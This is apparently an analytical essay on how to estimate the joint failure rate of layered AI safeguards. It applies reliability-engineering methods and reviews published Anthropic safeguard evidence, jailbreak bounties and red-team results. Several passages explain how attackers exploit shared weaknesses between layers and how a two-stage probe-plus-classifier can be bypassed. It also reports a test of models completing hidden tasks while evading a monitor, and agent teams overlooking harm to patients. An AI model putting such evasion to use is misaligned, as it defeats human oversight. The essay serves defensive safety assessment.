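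Even a perfect table would not give a joint failure rate, because a technique gets the same mark whether its chance of failure is 2% or 90%, and two techniques vulnerable to the same condition may fail in different cases. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and other safeguards around a finished model. It is mainly useful in a safety case as a template. A developer could fill in the same table for its own layers and find the conditions under which none of them is likely to work.

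### Limits that hold without independence

A developer that knows only the separate miss rates of two layers can still say something definite about their joint miss rate J:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The share of cases that get past both layers can be no higher than the better layer's miss rate, because any case that gets past both must also get past the better one. The lower limit is normally zero for layers that are good enough to use. It rises above zero only when the two miss rates add up to more than 100%. If one layer misses 60% of cases and the other misses 70%, the rates add up to 130%, so at least 30% of cases must get past both.

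The upper limit applies to any number of layers, so Dung and Mai's ten techniques with 10% failure rates support only a claim that the whole stack fails at most 10% of the time. An extra layer lowers the limit only if it has a lower failure rate than every other layer or if testers have measured it jointly with another layer. The measured joint miss rate for any pair is also an upper limit for the whole stack, if the other layers don't interfere with that pair.

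Developers can often get a much lower limit by separating different kinds of attack. Suppose half of all attacks are direct requests and half are instructions hidden in documents. Layer A misses 2% of the direct requests and 30% of the hidden instructions, and layer B does the reverse. Each layer misses 16% overall, so the simple upper limit is 16%. But at most 2% of each kind of attack can get past both layers, so the joint miss rate can't exceed 2%. This is lower than the 2.6% from multiplying the overall rates.

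All these rates come from samples, so the developer should use the upper end of each confidence interval. If the best layer had no misses in 300 independent trials, the developer can claim only that the stack's miss rate is at most about 1%, at 95% confidence, however many other layers it has.

### The beta factor

The upper limit assumes the worst possible overlap between failures, which is often far too pessimistic. Engineers commonly use a compromise, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a layer's failures that come from a common cause. According to IGEM, the British gas engineers' institution, the basic model applies to two redundant items where the accident happens only if both fail.

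Suppose both layers have the same miss rate p. A common cause accounts for βp of the misses and defeats both layers at once. The remaining misses, (1 − β)p for each layer, are independent. The joint miss rate is then approximately

J ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each layer misses 1% of cases and β is 10%, both layers together miss 0.1% + 0.008%, or about 0.11%. Multiplying the two miss rates would give 0.01%.

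| β | Joint miss rate of two layers at 1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1% |

When β is 10%, the common cause accounts for more than 90% of the joint misses, so adding a third layer that is vulnerable to the same cause would only reduce the rate from 0.108% to slightly over 0.1%.

Improving each layer separately may also do little to reduce the joint miss rate. Suppose better training cuts each layer's independent misses from 0.9% to 0.1% but leaves shared misses at 0.1%. Each layer's miss rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, but the joint miss rate barely changes, and β rises from 10% to 50%. A developer that kept using 10% would calculate a joint miss rate of 0.02%, about a fifth of the true rate.

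Choosing β is difficult because AI developers have nothing comparable to the long records of equipment failures that other industries can use to estimate it. The measured results suggest that β can be high for similar layers. It would have to be about 46% to reproduce the joint miss rate of the Haiku and Opus judges in Yang's gate study. A developer without joint tests should therefore show its result for a wide range of β values and use the map of common causes to justify any low value.

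### What separately written programs showed

Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s. Some hoped to make programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, all the versions run, and the majority output is used. This could give very high reliability if the versions failed independently.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the project among themselves. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and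 compared their answers with those of a trusted version.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much more dependent than that average suggests. One program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on 97 tests. A program from the University of Virginia failed on 94 of those 97, although it failed on only 0.23% of all tests. On those 97 tests, using either program as a backup for the other would have added very little.

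The students made similar mistakes without copying one another. For example, more than one handled only one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every test that the second failed. About half of the faults in the experiment involved two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs and that it did not show that N-version programming was useless. Some of the method's supporters still objected, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

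Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 programs from the original specification, and 48 passed the entry test. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. In an AI stack, the written policy on harmful content plays the same role as the specification, and two very different classifiers can fail together because they both faithfully apply a definition that omits something.

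Redundancy still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. A second layer can therefore deserve credit even if it isn't independent, but that credit has to be based on measuring the layers together, as the programs were measured here.

### Why difficulty alone is enough

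Shared failures can occur without a shared textbook or training set. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. If two programs come from separate random choices, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

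J = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the programs' average failure rates, and the variance is the excess over that product. Eckhardt and Lee conclude that the programs fail independently only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard, because otherwise the variance is above zero.

In the earlier example with 100 hard cases out of 1,000, two layers each missed 60% of the hard cases and 5% of the rest. The average of θ is 10.5%, and its square is 1.1%. The variance of θ adds 2.7 percentage points, giving a joint miss rate of 3.8%.

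When two layers are of different kinds, each has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance. If the cases that are hard for one layer tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independent layers would. This is the theoretical reason to combine, for example, a text classifier with a limit on what an agent can access. A developer can't determine from this alone how large the benefit is for a particular pair.

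### A second layer that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a special case in which multiplication is justified. The idea arose from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and might have no design faults.

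The argument uses two probabilities. The first, p_A, is the chance that the main system fails when the plant needs it. The second, p_B, is the chance that the backup contains any fault that could make it fail. p_B concerns the backup's design as a whole rather than its miss rate.

If the backup is perfect, the plant is safe even when the main system fails. If the backup is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the main system does. The plant can therefore be in danger only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Once the two probabilities are known, a fault somewhere in the backup says nothing about whether the main system will fail on this particular occasion, so

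P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Hard cases can't break this argument, because the backup is either perfect for all of them or counted as useless.

Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and the same misunderstanding of the plant could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance C for common causes, which gives C + P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the product is also one in 100,000, and the total is two in 100,000. Cutting the backup's chance of being imperfect to 0.1% would reduce the total only to 1.1 in 100,000.

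The backup must be simple enough that a claim of perfection is believable. The evidence might include a precise specification, a mathematical proof that the design meets it, and testing without failures. If the backup fails even once in testing, the claim no longer holds and the developer has to replace the backup. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues repeat in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that the simple product can be used only in these special cases.

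No classifier or refusal training in use today qualifies, because testers have already seen both fail. Fixed rules don't automatically qualify either, since the rule layer in Yang's study missed 13% of harmful actions. The best candidates are narrow restrictions on what a system can do. An agent without the password to a production database can't delete it, however persuasive the attacker is. Experts could examine the permission system and estimate the chance that it has a flaw.

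Suppose they put that chance at 5%, and an AI monitor misses 1% of attempted deletions. The limit is then 0.05%, before adding C. This average can mislead because it combines a 95% chance that no deletion ever gets through with a 5% chance that as many as one attempt in 100 does.

Such a claim also covers only the harm that the restriction prevents. It is possible to state precisely that an agent must not delete a database, but much harder to state precisely that an assistant must not help somebody build a weapon, so the argument does not cover most misuse safeguards.

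### How older industries limit the credit

Engineers in chemical plants and other process industries use layer of protection analysis to assess one accident at a time, such as an overfilled tank. They credit a safeguard as an independent layer only if it could prevent that accident by itself, doesn't depend on whatever started the accident or on another credited layer, and can be tested and audited. If the tank overfills because a level sensor breaks, they give no credit to an alarm that reads the same sensor, however reliable the alarm is.

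The same rule would be easy to apply to an AI stack. Account bans that depend on classifier alerts would get no credit against an attack that the classifiers can't detect. They could still get credit against other attacks, because the engineers repeat the analysis for each one.

The 2026 draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, similarly explains that redundant equipment can't protect against failures that affect every copy, such as those caused by design errors, software errors, bad maintenance or a large fire. These common-cause failures, rather than the number of copies, limit the system's overall reliability, and claims of high reliability are credible only with measures such as diversity and physical separation.

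Several of the draft's other principles deal with particular common causes:

- The main safety systems should detect faults in different ways, preferably by measuring different variables.
- A failure in less important equipment should not spread to more important equipment.
- A supporting service, such as a power supply, normally counts as part of the safety system that needs it.
- Where engineers can't demonstrate that one software system is reliable enough, they may add a second that uses different technology, and the design should help show that the two don't share systematic faults.

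Littlewood and Rushby reported in 2012 that British assessors commonly refused to accept a claimed failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system. For common-cause failures in civil nuclear systems, the recommended limit was one in 100,000. Suppose a plant has five redundant pumps that each fail once in 100 demands. Multiplying their failure probabilities gives one in ten billion, but under that limit the operator could claim no better than one in 100,000.

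These caps are conventions rather than experimental results. They allow for unforeseen mistakes, which a detailed calculation would leave out. An AI developer could adopt a cap too, but the nuclear figure would be hard to defend for classifiers that miss several percent of attacks. ONR is also wary of reliability figures for software. In its guidance for inspectors, it says that traditional methods of assessing reliability don't suit computer-based safety systems, and asks for several separate lines of evidence instead.

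### What changes when the system is an AI

The older methods assume that nobody times a fault, such as a pump failure, for when the backup is weakest. An attacker looks for those conditions. In the example with 100 hard cases, the joint miss rate was 3.8% when all 1,000 cases were equally likely. An attacker who learned to send only hard cases would get past both layers 36% of the time, even though neither layer had changed.

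The upper limit on J still holds if the developer calculates it for every kind of attack and uses the worst result, but an attacker may find a kind that nobody tested. A beta factor estimated from past incidents can become too low as soon as attackers discover a shared weakness. In Littlewood and Rushby's argument, a patient attacker can bring p_A close to 1 by retrying until the monitor misses an attack. That leaves only p_B, which raises the claim in the database example from 0.05% to 5%.

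Attackers can also make several layers fail for the same reason. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, attacks developed against one model often work on others with a similar structure, and poisoned training data can affect every layer that learns from it.

Frequent updates are another problem because each one could invalidate the last joint test, and one bad update could weaken several layers at once. The ONR draft allows changes to a safety system's configuration only through secure, specially engineered means under strict administrative control. The developer in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, which is sensible when new attacks appear daily. A developer can lower the risk from updates by releasing changes to one layer at a time and keeping a simple layer outside the usual update process.

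*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring dependence again whenever a model changes. When one AI writes code and another checks it, the paper's test compares how often the checker misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that testers planted separately. The pair looks independent if the two rates are equal, but if the checker misses the writer's flaws three times as often as the planted ones, the developer should not multiply the two AIs' failure rates.

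Finally, layers can change each other's behavior. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports an example among AI agents that were supposed to cooperate. The researchers asked either a single agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favor.

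The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The difference was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. With two less capable models, it was five points or less.

The agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was harming patients, or to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Accounting for those three behaviors reduced the gap to four points, so they explained 84% of it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after research on human bystanders who fail to help when others are present.

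Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. This matters for layered safeguards because every formula above treats a layer's miss rate as fixed. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions when working alone, but two reviewers who rely on each other miss 35% each. Even if their misses are independent, 12% of harmful actions get past both, more than one reviewer would miss alone. The upper limit on J still holds when calculated from the miss rates in the stack, but not when calculated from the rates the developer measured with each reviewer alone.

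The study is only indirect evidence about safeguards. Its agents were all Claude models, and they were building software, not blocking attacks. Another Claude model judged their behavior from the transcripts and knew in advance how each program had performed. In a second task, building a news recommender, the teams again did worse, but the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The effect is also more plausible for AI agents and human reviewers than for ordinary classifiers, which aren't given information about other classifiers.

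The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. With both measures, most teams did about as well as a single agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that human reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. A developer can check whether these measures work in its own stack by planting known harmful actions and comparing how often each reviewer misses them when working alone and when others are also checking.

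## Reviewing the evidence developers have published

An outside reviewer usually has to work from what the developer publishes. Anthropic has published enough about its safeguards for a partial review. In May 2025 it argued in detail that one stack of safeguards was good enough for release, and in September 2026 it described a newer stack that three outside organizations had also attacked.

### Anthropic's report of May 2025

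The older document, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), concerns people who want a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic assumes that someone with basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks that preserve the quality of the model's answers. Its stated goal is to put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. It sets no numerical target because it thinks nobody can yet confidently estimate the risk of a catastrophe involving these weapons.

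| Layer | Published result | Test and adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | No figure | |
| Input and output classifiers together | Blocked 99.7% | 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 biology questions |
| The same | Blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for an earlier version | Successful attacks that bounty hunters wrote against an early version |
| The same | Blocked 64.6% and 72.3% | Two public question sets with no adversary, which Anthropic did not aim to block completely |
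| The same | Blocked 100% | Material from an internal trial on planning an attack |
| Earlier classifiers | Four people got all eight answers, out of 339 who got the first | Public challenge on chemical weapons |
| Offline monitoring, user vetting, threat intelligence | No figure | |
| Bounties | No count of jailbreaks found | Outsiders paid $1,500 to $26,000 |
| Rapid response | Cut attack success from 11% to 0.53% | Classifier retrained on the older half of 16,000 red-team prompts and tested on the newer half |

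Anthropic ran the automated tests itself, while outsiders carried out the attacks in the public challenge and the bounty program. The public version leaves out the details of the threat models and of the safeguards that apply when another company hosts the model.

In most of these tests, Anthropic counted a case as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the answer. The results are therefore joint figures for two layers, which are more useful than two separate figures. But a reviewer can't tell from them what each classifier contributes. From a joint miss rate of 0.3%, a reviewer can conclude only that each classifier alone misses at least 0.3%.

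### Working through the main claim

Anthropic's most specific claim is a forecast that the public will have an effective universal jailbreak on no more than one day in every five to ten. For this to hold, such jailbreaks must be hard to find or quick to fix. Anthropic adds that the ones people do find tend to produce worse answers.

Most of the evidence on difficulty comes from the public challenge. The four people who got all eight answers took at least 33 hours each and averaged 50. That is good evidence about determined human attackers, but Anthropic points out that the classifiers it planned to release were smaller and had a lower target for false refusals, so they might be easier to bypass.

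The 99.7% does come from the classifiers meant for release, but the 10,000 examples derive from only 25 questions, or 400 per question if Anthropic spread them evenly. If results for examples from the same question have a modest correlation of 0.1, the standard correction for near-copies, Leslie Kish's design effect, leaves about as much information as 245 independent prompts. The best estimate of the miss rate is still 0.3%, but the upper 95% limit is then a little under 2%. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and any reviewer would have to assume some value because Anthropic did not publish results by question.

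The evidence that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse is weaker. Graders counted how many expected details each answer contained. Across the eight questions, passing answers in the challenge averaged 4.8 points and an unprotected model's answers averaged 7.0. Anthropic describes the unprotected scores as consistently much higher, but on one question the jailbroken answers scored better, 4.8 to 4.4. Anthropic acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so part of the gap arises because they stopped trying to improve their answers.

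Retraining a classifier on variations of a reported attack took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though releasing it could add days. The fix raised false refusals on one set of hard biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

A reviewer can convert the forecast into a time between jailbreak discoveries, which Anthropic could check. The share of days with a working public jailbreak is roughly the number of days each one works divided by the number of days between discoveries. If a fix takes five days, the forecast corresponds to one new jailbreak every 25 to 50 days. If it takes ten, the forecast corresponds to one every 50 to 100 days. Anthropic published neither the time between discoveries nor how long past jailbreaks worked, so the forecast remains an expert judgment.

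A correct forecast would mean that the safeguards stop 80% to 90% of dangerous requests only if the timing of those requests were unrelated to whether a jailbreak is available. The next table gives the share of dangerous requests that succeed, assuming that a public jailbreak always works and that the safeguards stop them all on days without one.

| When attackers ask | Jailbreak open 1 day in 10 | Jailbreak open 1 day in 5 |
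|---|---|---|
| On random days (independence) | 10% | 20% |
| Half of the questions wait for an open day (partial dependence) | 55% | 60% |
| All questions wait for an open day (full dependence) | 100% | 100% |

Full dependence is plausible for some attackers, since people can by definition find a publicly known jailbreak with a simple search. The safeguards would then only delay these attackers. With five open days in every 50, an attacker who starts looking on a random day would wait about 20 days on average. Anthropic's threat model makes the middle row more likely, because a novice who needs advice on a failed experiment can't ask about it in advance.

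Independence also matters in one of the report's qualitative arguments. Anthropic considers an attacker who buys a private jailbreak on the black market. Somebody would have to find the jailbreak well before the bounty hunters do and sell it only to people who keep it secret, and the attacker would have to be among the buyers. Anthropic judges this combination unlikely. But a market price far above the $26,000 bounty could make all three conditions more likely at once. If each had a one-in-ten chance, an invented figure, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand if they were independent and one in ten if they always occurred together. Anthropic partly anticipates this problem and plans to watch for signs that jailbreaks are worth more than it pays.

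The published evidence supports only a narrower claim, that the two classifiers together stopped nearly all known jailbreak methods on 25 biology questions and that an earlier version took skilled people at least 33 hours to defeat. The published figures aren't enough to establish a miss rate for the whole stack or to calculate the correlation between any two of its layers.

Later evidence on the human effort needed comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which compares a new automated red-teaming system with the bounties Anthropic ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months. Attackers may not have a system as good, but an attack could clearly achieve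 more than the best human submission did.

A layer can also be missing from some traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. In its 2025 report, Anthropic had promised ongoing tests of whether its safeguards performed consistently across its products. Because a classifier that is off catches nothing, however well it scored in tests, a reviewer should ask for evidence that each layer was running on every route to the model.

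### The Fable 5.1 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the newer stack. These are the same model with different safeguards. Anybody can use Fable, but Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

| What the testers attacked | Result | Test and adversary | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 94.67% harmless responses | Single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, no adversary | Anthropic |
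| The model with the instructions it receives on claude.ai | 99.53% harmless responses | The same | Anthropic |
| Cyber classifier system | Top of the scale | Harmful cyber examples | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1 with safeguards | About as robust as Fable 5 | An AI attacker with 400 calls that sees when the system blocks it | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1 with safeguards | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone | 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | Trajectory Labs |
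| Fable 5.1 with safeguards | No output usable as a weapon | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | 10a Labs |
| Fable 5.1 with safeguards | Useful answers to 0 of 100 harmful and 2 of 100 dual-use questions | An automated attacker | Gray Swan |

The cyber safeguards have two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate classifier then examines that traffic and uses the probe's result to help determine whether to block it.

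This arrangement looks like two layers, but multiplying their miss rates would be badly wrong. The classifier never sees a request that the probe fails to pass on, so a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. If the probe misses a share *p* and the classifier misses a share *q* of what it receives, the combined miss rate is

p + (1 − p)q

With invented miss rates of 2% and 3%, the two stages together miss 4.9% of harmful requests. Multiplying the rates would give 0.06%, about 80 times too low. The design has other advantages, since the classifier examines less traffic and the system blocks a harmless request only if it triggers both stages. But if the probe misses a harmful request, only the model's own refusals protect against it. Anthropic's cyber chapter gives results for the two stages together, which is the right figure for the stack, but no separate miss rate for the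 probe.

The harmless response rates do isolate the effect of one layer, the instructions on claude.ai. These cut the share of harmful responses by a factor of eleven, from 5.33% to 0.47%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 0.34%. Customers who connect their own software to the model don't get those instructions by default, so their safeguards differ. Anthropic writes that its production safeguards helped make up for some weaker results in longer conversations, but it gives no figure there for how much.

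A reviewer can't combine these rates with a classifier's score unless somebody has run the classifier on the requests the model answered. The same is true of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards.

The outside tests give more direct evidence about the whole stack. Gray Swan got no useful answers to 100 harmful questions, which supports an upper limit of about 3% on the rate of such answers for that attacker and that kind of question. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that Fable had given only help that its policy allows. In four sessions, however, the testers ended up with a working exploit after a weaker second model supplied the critical steps.

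Whether those four sessions count as failures depends on the definition of a miss. No layer let through a request it should have blocked, yet the testers obtained the harmful result. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. That may be true, and giving the same testers the same four tasks with only a weaker model could settle it.

Anthropic also reports how well its monitors catch the model itself. In LinuxArena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden task without detection, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview, an older model, succeeded 15% of the time in both settings against an earlier, weaker monitor. The model and the monitor both improved between the two tests, and the net effect was a higher success rate with reasoning off and a slightly lower one with it on.

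Some newer monitors use interpretability tools, which researchers build to understand what happens inside a model. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company was running monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A safety case could still count these monitors as an additional layer if the developer measured what they catch that the other layers miss.

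### The critique from safety engineers

In a March 2026 critique, Feakins and colleagues make a broader complaint about arguments of this kind. AI developers justify using safety cases by pointing to the record of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if developers also adopt the methods behind it, and they find several departures from those methods. One published template, for example, gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Other proposals treat the release decision separately from the rest of development, or divide the safety case by stage of training.

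One proposal is to start with hazards instead of test results. For each hazard, the developer first tries to remove it, then reduces its likelihood or severity, and records the risk that remains. A named risk owner decides whether to accept that risk. The owner can apply the British regulatory standard that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which means that they can stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The developer tracks this work in a hazard log throughout the system's life.

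The example from Feakins and colleagues covers two hazards, a model that helps with weapons and a model that feigns good behavior. A diagram connects the overall goal to controls during development, during deployment and after release, and then to the evidence for each control. A similar diagram would help reviewers of Anthropic's 2025 report, where the evidence on one layer is sometimes several pages from the claim it supports. Anthropic already does part of what Feakins and colleagues ask, since it lists seven ways an attacker might succeed and makes one officer responsible for reassessment. But its report deals with safeguards around a model that already has the dangerous ability, and they would also want to know whether changes to the training data could have reduced that ability.

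Their proposal doesn't solve the problem of joint failure. In a short example on weapons, they reduce the risk first with training on human feedback and then with deliberative alignment, another kind of safety training. Both methods change the same model, so one weakness could defeat both, and the example leaves out how often that happens. They could easily add a separate claim under each hazard in their diagram about how often the controls fail together.

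How well the methods transfer is also uncertain. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases apart from security cases, which deal with deliberate attacks. Safeguards against misuse face attackers who adapt, so a complete argument for them probably needs both traditions.

### Secrecy and confidential review

Developers have a good reason not to publish everything a reviewer would want, because a table of conditional miss rates by subject and method would show attackers where to concentrate. Anthropic explains in its roadmap that it redacts information to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling threat actors too much about its current protections. All its full-time employees, its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust that helps govern the company can read the unredacted version.

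The security argument for withholding information is stronger for some details than for others. Attack prompts, thresholds and the name of the weakest layer are clearly useful to an attacker. The number of independent test cases, or a joint miss rate for the whole stack with its confidence interval, is much less useful. A developer could also publish whether it had tested for dependence between layers without publishing the results. Intellectual property is a separate reason for withholding information, and a reviewer should not accept it as a security argument.

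Confidential review can partly address the rest. For example, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR used a version with five passages that the public did not see, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark every place where its conclusions depended on nonpublic evidence. The review did not concern misuse safeguards, but the same arrangement would also work for a table showing which layers missed each test case. The reviewer could check the correlations between the layers' misses and publish only a judgment on whether they support the claim.

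Readers then have to trust the reviewer, who may depend on the company for access. A review also helps only if it takes place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a section on the scope of its redactions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the report but had not, and recommends one next time. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and its roadmap sets a target of December 15, 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support such evaluators' access, funding and independence.

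### When to measure again

A miss rate describes a particular stack at a particular time. In its 2025 report, Anthropic promises to reassess its whole argument at least once a year, and to investigate and act within 30 days if it learns of a change that could seriously weaken that argument. It also promises a check before releasing a substantially different model, putting an existing model in a new kind of product, or offering a new form of access, such as letting customers train a model further.

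**A new model** can change how a layer performs even if the safeguards stay the same. Without special instructions, Fable 5 gave harmful responses to 3.1% of the harmful requests in Anthropic's test, and Fable 5.1 to 5.3%. On claude.ai, the two models' rates were almost equal. Reusing the 3.1% figure for Fable 5.1 without special instructions would have understated its misses by more than two fifths. Developers also have little time for new tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, ten weeks after the card for version 5.1.

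Changing a safeguard's threshold affects both how many harmful requests it misses and how many harmless ones it refuses. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology. Most of the requests that now get through may well be harmless, but Anthropic warns in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The cases nearest the threshold therefore need retesting, including a test of whether the remaining layers catch the harmful ones.

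Changing the order of layers, or the rule for combining them, can matter as much as adding a layer. Suppose a developer changes the earlier example so that the probe and the classifier both examine all traffic and either can block it alone. If their miss rates on all harmful traffic are 2% and 3%, the combined miss rate falls from nearly 5% to at most 2%, but false refusals probably rise. The old measurement of the combined system no longer applies, even though neither component has changed.

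A new threat can be a new kind of attacker or a new kind of harm. Anthropic's automated red-teaming results are one reason to repeat tests that relied on human experts. The developer should decide in advance what finding would require action. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have crossed it.

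**After a bypass is discovered**, a developer should test more than the repair. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier, which blocked the jailbreak technique that led to US export controls "in over 99% of cases." That figure covers one known technique. Anthropic's 2025 test of rapid response had a better design because it trained the classifier on older attacks and measured it on later ones. A developer repairing a bypass should do the same, then let attackers search for a new way through the whole repaired stack and check how many harmless requests the stack now refuses.
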